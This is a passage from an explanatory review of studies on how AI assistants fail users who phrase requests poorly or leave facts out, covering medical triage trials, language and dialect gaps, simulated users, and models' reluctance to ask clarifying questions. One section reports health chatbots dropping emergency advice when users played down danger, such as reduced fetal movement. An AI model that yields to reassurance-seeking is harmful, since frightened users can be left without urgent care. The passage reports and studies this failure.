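The closest evidence for newer commercial models comes from health questions. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others expressed the same need in less technical, less organised language, as someone with low health literacy might. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

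The five models did not repeat the refusals and errors of the 2024 models. They answered almost every question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five left out more when the wording suggested low health literacy. Those answers scored about 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale of missing substance and included fewer concrete next steps. Informal language made no difference on that scale, which suggests the models were responding to signs of what the user knew rather than to casual phrasing.

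Shorter answers may suit someone who finds reading hard. Xu and colleagues marked answers down for leaving out information, such as when to see a doctor, but not for using plain language. When they told the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language, the omission score improved by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but got slightly worse for DeepSeek. Unlike the biography experiment, this study changed the wording of requests rather than the user's stated identity. It also excluded emergencies, so it is not known whether these models would leave out advice to call an ambulance.

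The most drastic rewording is to ask in another language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions were about general knowledge and others about local culture. To compare sets of different difficulty, they used a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

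Here *b* is the difficulty of the question and *θ* is the model's ability in that language on that type of question. On general questions, average ability was 0.79 lower in the local language than in English. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in the local language would have a 69% chance in English. For Telugu and Nepali, the gap was 1.22, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%.

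On questions about local culture, the gap for those two languages shrank to 0.27, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 57%. Zhang and colleagues subtract this gap from the other and treat the difference, 0.95, as the advantage of asking in the local language. They conclude that the local language gives models better access to local knowledge, but that the models' weaker grasp of the language hides this advantage. In Chinese and French, the advantage was large enough for models to do better on local questions in the local language than in English.

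An assistant that quietly translated every request into English might therefore give the woman in Denmark better advice about her headache but worse answers to some questions about local life. The study did not test Danish. It also kept only translations that native speakers had approved, whereas nobody would check the translation of her request.

### When wording changes a decision

An average loss of a tenth of a point can matter when an answer amounts to a decision, such as whether to see a doctor. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts alone. Simple programs added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A language model made the messages sound hesitant or dramatic, or swapped or removed the patient's gender.

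The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a specialist medical model answered them. Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or similar resource. Models can give different advice in response to the same message, so the researchers measured how much more often the advice changed when they altered the message than when they repeated the original.

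Advice about managing at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often on average, with increases of 12.9 points for dramatic language, 9.8 for hesitant language and 7.0 for typos. Changes towards less care became 4.6 points more common on average, and changes that were mistakes according to clinicians' answers became 4.1 points more common. Typos mostly changed the advice in both directions, and their shift towards managing at home was too small to distinguish from chance. Dramatic language and all-lower-case text shifted the advice more clearly towards managing at home, by 6.5 and 5.2 points.

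Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, but more of the errors now left people without care they needed. A test that reported only accuracy would not have shown this.

The researchers also ran 1,333 other cases as vignettes and as simulated consultations. In these cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by about seven points on average, and by similar amounts whether the change was typos, capital letters or the patient's gender. The effects would probably differ more if the models were reacting to poor writing in particular. The models seem instead to be sensitive to changes in general, which would affect careful writers too, though people who type with difficulty would be affected more often.

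Hesitant language may change the medical facts that a message conveys. A patient who says a headache "possibly" came on suddenly has given weaker evidence than one who is sure, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave altered messages to 36 medical students and four models. The hesitant versions included phrases such as "kind of" and "possibly". The models' recommendations changed more with style and gender than the students' did.

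No student saw two versions of the same case, and the students often disagreed with each other. Both should have made them look less consistent, so the result suggests that the models gave style more weight than trained readers thought it deserved. But the students are an imperfect standard, because they recommended managing at home far more often than the models, which hardly ever did so in this experiment.

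When rewording a request changes a system's decision, the system may be biased against a group, or its decisions may partly depend on luck. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tries to separate the two. Language models rewrote 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, which varied by age, education, social status and type of area. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they received money. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

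Priest broke down the differences in how one of the three systems responded to versions of the same complaint. Consistent reactions to style accounted for an estimated 1.6% of these differences. Most of the rest came from incidental factors, such as which model did the rewriting, the exact paraphrase and the order of the system's options. Someone who loses money this way could have won with another paraphrase in the same style, so teaching them to write more formally would help little.

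The remedy depends on which problem a system has. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed an estimated 94% of GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels and 87% of its gap between status levels. It did not make individual decisions more stable, and in another system it reversed two of the gaps. The rewriting also sometimes altered facts. Two models that checked a sample of the original rewrites found changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, although decisions also varied among versions that passed both checks.

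### One message with all the facts in it

Priest also changed the facts of some complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error. All three systems reacted 49 to 387 times more strongly to such changes than to changes in style. Leaving out a relevant fact may therefore affect the response far more than the wording does.

In tests of wording, researchers try to keep the facts the same in every version, so a man who fell off a ladder would mention the fall in perfect English, in broken English and in capital letters. These tests can show what happens to people who know what matters but express it badly, and to people whom a model treats as members of a group. They provide little evidence about people who don't know what matters, and none about people who haven't decided what they want, such as a tenant unsure whether to leave.

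These tests also provide little evidence about what happens after the first answer. Zhou and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, and argue that a poor first answer already harms the user, who has to spend time and effort repairing it. How much harm it does depends on whether the user notices the problem. A fluent writer who receives a thin draft of an email can ask for a better one, whereas someone with little English may send it without seeing what is missing. A user could also recover from a bad start by replying "I don't understand" or by mentioning the stiff neck they had left out.

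The simulated consultations in *The Medium is the Message* went beyond one message, but a language model played the patient, working from a complete description of the case. The simulation could include misspelled symptoms, but it couldn't reproduce patients who leave out a symptom because they don't realize it's important, or who close the chat after a condescending reply.

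## Trials with real people, and how simulated users differ

Real people choose what to tell a chatbot and what to do with its reply. A test that rewords a fixed message leaves out both steps. Bean and colleagues included both in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, and recorded how often the right answer remained after each step.

### Where the Oxford trial lost the right answer

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two of them. They chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind that choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, drew up the list of conditions that counted as relevant.

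Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a site they trusted, usually the NHS's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

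| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 from the second to the third. The larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

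The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the people with chatbots, which means the control group named one in somewhat under half of their answers. The trial did not test why, but one possibility is that a web page about headaches mentions sudden onset and stiff necks to every reader, whether or not the reader thought to ask.

Participants in all four groups did equally badly at choosing a health service. They picked the right one 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models on their own picked correctly in 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong service.

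### Telling the model too little

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. One person playing a patient with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

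An expression barrier explains little of this, since all the participants spoke English and the scenarios gave them the relevant facts in everyday words. But the scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying, so participants had to work out which facts to pass on. This is a knowledge barrier, much like that of the man who fell off a ladder. Some omissions may also have come from lack of effort, because participants were not in pain and received £2.25 for taking part. A person with real gallstones would probably say where it hurts, but might not realise that the timing of the attacks matters.

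The two people who described a brain bleed to GPT-4o and got opposite advice show how much one detail can change a model's response. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. Both messages still gave the model enough information to recommend emergency help, which the NHS tells people with an extremely painful headache and a stiff neck to get. Advice to lie down in a dark room was therefore wrong for either message.

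The models made other mistakes that no user could have prevented. Twice, a model built its answer around a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Twice, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to a person in Britain.

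Participants also narrowed the conversation themselves. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which a model can answer without bringing up anything else. One person seems to have held back a symptom on purpose, to check the model's suggestion against it later, and an assistant that assumes its user is reporting everything will misread this person too.

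### Failing to use the answer

The larger loss came after the model replied. On average, the model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

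Better questions from the user would not solve this, because someone who does not know that a sudden headache is dangerous would also struggle to choose between "migraine" and "subarachnoid haemorrhage" when a chatbot offers both. Some participants seem to have judged by tone, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others noticed when a conversation was going wrong. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the participant steered it to the right conclusion.

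Medical knowledge probably makes both steps easier. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who used a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. The cases and the task differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the gap between the two trials cannot be attributed to knowledge alone. But the rheumatology trial shows that people can gain a great deal from a model's medical knowledge if they can describe a case and assess the reply.

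### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now far behind the best. No published trial appears to have studied ordinary people using 2026 models for decisions like these. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a much larger trial of the same kind, comparing a language model with ordinary internet search. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

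Higher scores on medical exams are a poor guide to what such a trial would find. In several of the Oxford scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of exam questions on the topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. A newer model could narrow this gap by asking about symptoms people leave out and by saying clearly which possibility matters most. Google has tested a health assistant designed to ask for missing information. More medical knowledge alone would do little to help, since the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts.

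The main evidence on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's 2026 consumer health tool, comes from a test without users, and researchers disagree about what it measured. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The prompts required the tool to choose one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to an emergency department, and barred it from asking questions.

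Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not through ChatGPT Health itself. They varied how the case was written and how the model had to answer. Overall accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%. The results for emergencies, which rest on just four of the cases, changed far more:

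| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 20.8% |

Much of the apparent danger in the prose answers comes from how they were scored by the judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also two of the six models tested. For a diabetic patient with signs of a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges often scored this as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet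 checked or reported, and 37% asked a direct question.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier version's claim that letting people write naturally restores the models' performance, because in the fuller test the models did slightly worse overall with natural wording and prose answers. They now argue that a single message and reply cannot test triage, since the model's reply often opens a conversation. That objection does not apply to the Oxford trial's participants, who could send as many messages as they liked. It does make the models' solo score of 56.3% less certain, because the models too had to choose from a fixed list.

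The Oxford transcripts also suggest a limit to this defence of the models. A conditional answer is sound advice for someone who has a meter and knows what ketones are, but it relies on the user to carry out the check, understand the result, and act on it or report back. More than half of the participants whose first message was incomplete never supplied the missing information.

### The same agent, different customers

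Medical advice is a hard test because neither the facts nor the right choice is obvious to the user, whereas online shoppers can usually say what they want. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to get help from an AI shopping *agent*, a model that can look up and change orders as well as talk about them. One task was to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a recently ordered type that held a litre, accepting a different material if necessary. The agent, always GPT-4o, succeeded only if it left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave the customer all the required information.

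It completed 50.6% of the tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It also grew with age:

| Age | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
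| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The last figure comes from only 22 people, whereas most of the other groups had about 40.

Among participants aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per country doing four tasks each, the study could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points.

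The study does not establish that the agent failed to understand African American English, because the researchers grouped people by race and by the dialect they said they used every day, not by what they typed. The two groups' messages were almost the same length and about equally polite. The clearest difference was in how often the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the item or payment method. This happened in 39.0% of tasks for African American English speakers and 25.2% for Standard American English speakers. The agent may have misread dialect, but the errors could also have come from trouble with the instructions, which were in standard English and sometimes contained a long chain of conditions.

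Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people from across the study and judged that the user was the main source of failure in 62.2% of them. They mention ambiguity, misunderstandings and users who followed only some of their instructions. Blaming the user assumes that it is the user's job to be precise. A good shop assistant would read back an ambiguous order before changing anything, so at least some of these failures could equally count against the agent.

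### When people ask similar questions

In an experiment in Kenya, small-business owners who asked an AI adviser similar questions did not benefit equally, which suggests that putting a request into words was not the main obstacle. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The others received guides to running a small business, which hardly anyone used. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and shops offering internet access.

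On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit, but its effect depended on how well a business had been doing beforehand. According to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the study's final version in a management journal, the adviser made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better.

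The researchers found that the two groups asked similar numbers and kinds of questions, received similar suggestions and were about as likely to act on them, but acted on different ones. Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic advice to cut prices and advertise, which can lose money if it does not suit the business. Owners of stronger businesses picked out specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

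How well people articulated their requests therefore seems to explain little of the gap. The median participant had a college degree, and probably few participants struggled to write a message. But the text analysis was exploratory, and two questions of the same kind can differ in how much they reveal about a business. For example, an owner who asks "How do I get more customers?" reveals less than one who asks the same question and adds that most of her customers buy on credit.

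The result is closer to the second loss in the Oxford trial, where people received useful suggestions but could not pick them out. The adviser had instructions to offer three to five suggestions per question, so the average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen. Choosing well takes knowledge of the trade, and probably also money to try things and customers who will respond. The experiment randomised access to the adviser but not the strength of the business, so it cannot show which of these mattered. A weaker business might have gained more from an adviser that first asked about its costs and then recommended one thing.

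### Why simulated users hide the problem

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so developers often test assistants with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer or patient. It receives a description of the person and their goal, and talks to the assistant until the task ends. Researchers have compared simulated users with real people on the same tasks, and the simulated users mostly make the assistant look better.

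Bean and colleagues reran their trial with GPT-4o as the patient, telling it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for real participants, and chose the right service in 57.3%. Since both kinds of patient started with the same scenario, the simulated ones must have passed on more of the relevant details, made better use of the replies, or both.

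The simulation also failed to show which scenarios real people would struggle with. Simulated patients' success rate at naming a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's. For choosing a service, the relation was weak, and in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. A developer who used simulated patients to find the scenarios where users need more help would often have worked on the wrong ones.

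Seshadri and colleagues measured the mismatch in their shopping tasks with a *calibration error*. They sorted the tasks into six levels according to how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, and calculated

$$E=\sum_{i} w_i\,\lvert h_i-s_i\rvert$$

where *h* is the agent's success rate with real people at level *i*, *s* is its success rate with simulated users, and *w* is the share of the human tasks at that level. A perfect simulator would score zero.

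The formula ignores the direction of each gap so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since the agent might succeed on a sixth simulated run after failing all five.

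Chance is less likely to explain the differences between groups, because they all had the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated scores. The error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American English speakers. Among younger participants, it was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. The agent's average success rate with simulated users on these tasks was 50%, almost the same as its rate with Standard American English speakers but more than ten points above its rate with African American English speakers. A developer who tested only in simulation would not have seen this gap between the two groups, even though the simulated rate was accurate for the first.

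In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison. They had 451 people do 165 shopping and airline tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

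The conversations suggest why. Of people's messages, 29% were very short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated user, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. A real customer might start by saying she needs help with a return, while a simulator tends to give the name, email address, order number and date in its first message. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often tried a different approach. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

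When a simulated user's opening message is fuller than a real user's would be, the assistant has nothing to draw out, so the test doesn't measure how well it helps people who struggle to explain themselves. An assistant that asks good questions then scores little better than one that never asks, and may score worse if the test rewards short conversations.

More capable models do not reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined measures of style, information, questions, reactions, results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent did worse with these four than with people, apparently because they followed the task poorly rather than because they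 were more lifelike.

Changing a simulator's prompt doesn't reliably improve it. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its error shrank by 4.9 points for African American English speakers but grew by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a persona based on their own findings on 50 tasks, the simulator's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

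The real people in these studies were also role-playing, following written instructions about orders they had never placed. Participants in the larger comparison were mostly English speakers in the United States. People with a real problem and little English may differ even more from the simulators.

Another weakness of the two shopping studies is that both measure success with the same automatic check of the database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had done what they needed. In 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded, and in 33% of those marked as successes, the participant thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some customers may have missed an error, and the check also rejects acceptable alternatives. The first study therefore shows a dialect gap in correctly changed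 orders, but the gap in customer satisfaction could be larger or smaller.

Simulators also need testing, and existing tests miss many faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users. For example, one simulated user approved broken work, another pursued the wrong goal, and another gave all its requirements at the start. Of the four published scoring methods they tried, three caught five or six of the faults, and the fourth, adapted from the comparison with 451 people, caught none. Their own method caught all ten, but they had designed it with such faults in mind. When they used it to compare six simulators, none came first on all three of its levels: ranking agents correctly, resembling users as a group, and staying true to the individual user.

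### Building simulators from local conversations

One response is to base each simulated user on a particular service's real users. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) did this for three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One screens people in India for a breathing programme, one supports teachers and parents of children with hearing problems in South Africa, and one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya.

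Local experts who run the services checked how each simulated user wrote, what they knew and what limited their choices against samples of earlier conversations. They then read the simulated conversations and asked for changes until the conversations looked representative. The Indian users mix Hindi and English, misspell the names of painkillers, and may know their long-term medicines only by colour and shape. One Kenyan user says she can afford maize flour but not the brown rice and oats that the service keeps recommending.

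A second set of instructions describes the situation that brings the person to the chatbot. The researchers knew that simulated users are too cooperative by default, so they wrote resistance into the instructions. These simulated users reveal symptoms gradually over up to ten turns, and many play down a danger after the chatbot points it out.

The chatbots often recognised an emergency but backed down when the user made light of it, even though the user had given no new information. For example, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then remarked that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that a few small movements could be normal. In the first Kenyan tests, the chatbot kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the software around it, it did so in all of them.

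These users can describe their symptoms well enough, but some minimise them because they are frightened or cannot afford the hospital or a day off work. An assistant that simply reassures them because they seem to want it is acting on their words rather than on what they would want if they knew the danger. It may also get a good rating for this.

Some failures came from the software around the language model, so retraining the model would not have fixed them. In one Kenyan conversation, the software ended the session after a polite reply, while a warning about high blood pressure was still unresolved. In another, a woman wrote about voices telling her to harm her baby, and the software sent her message to the main menu. Users would experience these failures as the assistant not listening.

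Mittal and colleagues ran more than 5,000 simulated turns but did not measure how closely the simulated conversations matched those with real users. The experts' approval is weaker evidence than such a comparison, because a conversation can look right to an expert and still contain more information than a real user would give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the simulated users' messages and judged the chatbots' replies. The lead authors work at UserTrace, the company behind the method, and have an interest in its success.

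The method is better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often they occur. If a chatbot drops an emergency warning in a simulated conversation, it could do the same in a real one. But a pass shows only that it handled the kinds of confusion the experts thought to include. For example, a simulated user leaves out a symptom only if someone wrote that omission into the script.

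## Tests of whether models ask when a request is unclear

When a request is incomplete, an assistant can ask for the missing information. Researchers test whether models do this by sending them unclear requests and checking whether the replies contain a question. The tests in this section use models as their developers released them, with no extra training in how to ask.

### What a request can leave out

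Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort unclear questions into four kinds:

- *A missing component.* "What's the capital?" does not name a country.
- *An unclear reference.* A question about when "the Giants" last reached the playoffs could mean the football team or the baseball team.
- *An open perspective or level of detail.* The date when the First World War "broke out" depends on whether the user means it politically or militarily.
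- *An open standard of judgement.* A request for the "best" smartwatches does not give the standard for "best".

An assistant can usually settle a missing country or an unclear team name with one short question. An unspecified standard, such as what counts as "best", is harder to settle because the user may not have one yet. The question "Best in what sense?" may only puzzle someone who has never weighed battery life against price.

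A request can also be clear and still leave out a crucial fact. If a man who fell off a ladder asks which painkiller to take for a headache, without mentioning the fall, his question has only one meaning. A model could therefore pass every test built on ambiguous wording and still not ask him whether he had fallen.

### Spotting ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one plausible answer. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they had to answer it. These are the results for six of the models:

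| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity but rarely act on it. The models did rarely ask for clarification, but they seem worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear questions about as often as ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, flagging ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones.

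These results suggest that models sometimes notice a gap in a request but don't ask about it, and sometimes miss the gap entirely, a distinction that matters for intent alignment.

The researchers repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages attached to the questions. Answers became more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question has an answer. Haiku's requests for clarification were better targeted with the passages, falling to only 0.5% on clear questions. Without them, it had asked slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

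The test itself partly explains the low rates. The prompt called for a direct answer, and a reply that named all three actresses would have counted as an answer. Such a reply might serve the user better than a question. The models are also well behind today's. It is unclear which Claude models were tested, because the paper lists them as version 3.5 in the text and 4.5 in one table.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on planning puzzles in which a person wants several things but has stated only some of them. The models saw the plan the person expected and had to name all the person's goals. These models also answered without asking any questions first, although, as in the trivia test, the prompt asked for an answer and did not mention questions. Qwen named the complete set of goals in 52% of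 one type of puzzle but only 12% of another. When the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another model answered on the person's behalf, results improved greatly for some types of puzzle.

### Thorough research into the wrong question

A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A wrong guess by a research agent wastes more, because the agent runs many searches and writes a long report before the user sees anything. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three such agents on questions from three existing test sets. They had a language model remove details from each question, then compared the agents' reports on the complete and vague versions.

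They sorted each agent's behaviour into asking the user, stating an assumption and carrying on, or showing no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the share of each behaviour for the vaguest versions of the questions. The last column shows the drop in a score for how well the report covered what the complete question called for.

| Agent | Test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Fall in score |
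|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 45% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 63% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 35% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 44% |
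| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 60% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 53% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 40% |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the other two models, but even it usually went ahead without detecting a problem. It asked mainly when a vague term had replaced a technical one, and hardly ever when the request was only missing a limit such as a time or place.

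The drops in score probably overstate the harm from guessing. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that only asked presumably scored close to zero. The vaguest questions also contained very little information, because the rewriting model was told to remove everything important. Smaller changes still lowered scores. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 on complete questions, 0.62 on questions without their limits of time, place or population, and 0.57 on questions with everyday words in place of technical terms.

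In one case, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score halved. Across the study, the share of citations that supported a report's claims did not fall significantly, even for the vaguest questions. A reader who checked the references would therefore find little sign that the report had answered a different question.

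Wen and colleagues advise users to state the limits of their question and to use precise technical terms. Researchers can do that, but people who don't know the subject well often can't. When "a fungus" replaced the species name in one question, DR Tulu's score dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, and people who have never heard the name have to write "a fungus". Even trained people struggled. In 176 of 203 cases where three junior scientists reworded a question after an unsatisfactory report, the final wording contained information missing from the first.

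### Questions that lean on a picture

Users can attach a photograph to show what they can't describe. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums. One person had unscrewed a hook and asked, in effect, "How do I remove this?" The researchers had GPT-5.1 write a fuller version of each question, which human reviewers then checked. In the fuller version of this example, the person asks how to remove the metal fitting left in the ceiling after detaching a white hook-shaped hanger.

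Each model saw the same picture with both versions of the question, and all six scored higher with the fuller one. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less than the fuller question did, since a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original question with search, compared with 57.6% on the fuller question without it.

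Only part of the gain comes from learning what the user wanted. GPT-5.1 also did some of the work of answering when it wrote the fuller versions, because it described what was in the picture and looked up the names of games and products. The photograph showed nearly everything that the user with the hook had left out. That user may need a model that reads pictures better, and a clarifying question could annoy them.

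Choi and colleagues also dropped questions that earlier models answered easily, so the sample is harder than everyday questions. In a trial with 100 English questions, four models gained only 3 to 7 points. The gain may be smaller because the models know more about the English-speaking world. Models shown orange bags beside a Korean country road suggested they were road markers or wasp traps, but the bags held sand for snowy weather.

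### Why models rarely ask

Su and Cardie blame preference learning, in which admitting that a question is ambiguous may not earn a high score. They did not test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after preference learning. Among the research agents, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 ran on the same software with the same tools, but DR Tulu, whose developers trained it specifically for research tasks, almost never asked. Training for complete reports may be the reason, but the two models differ in many other ways.

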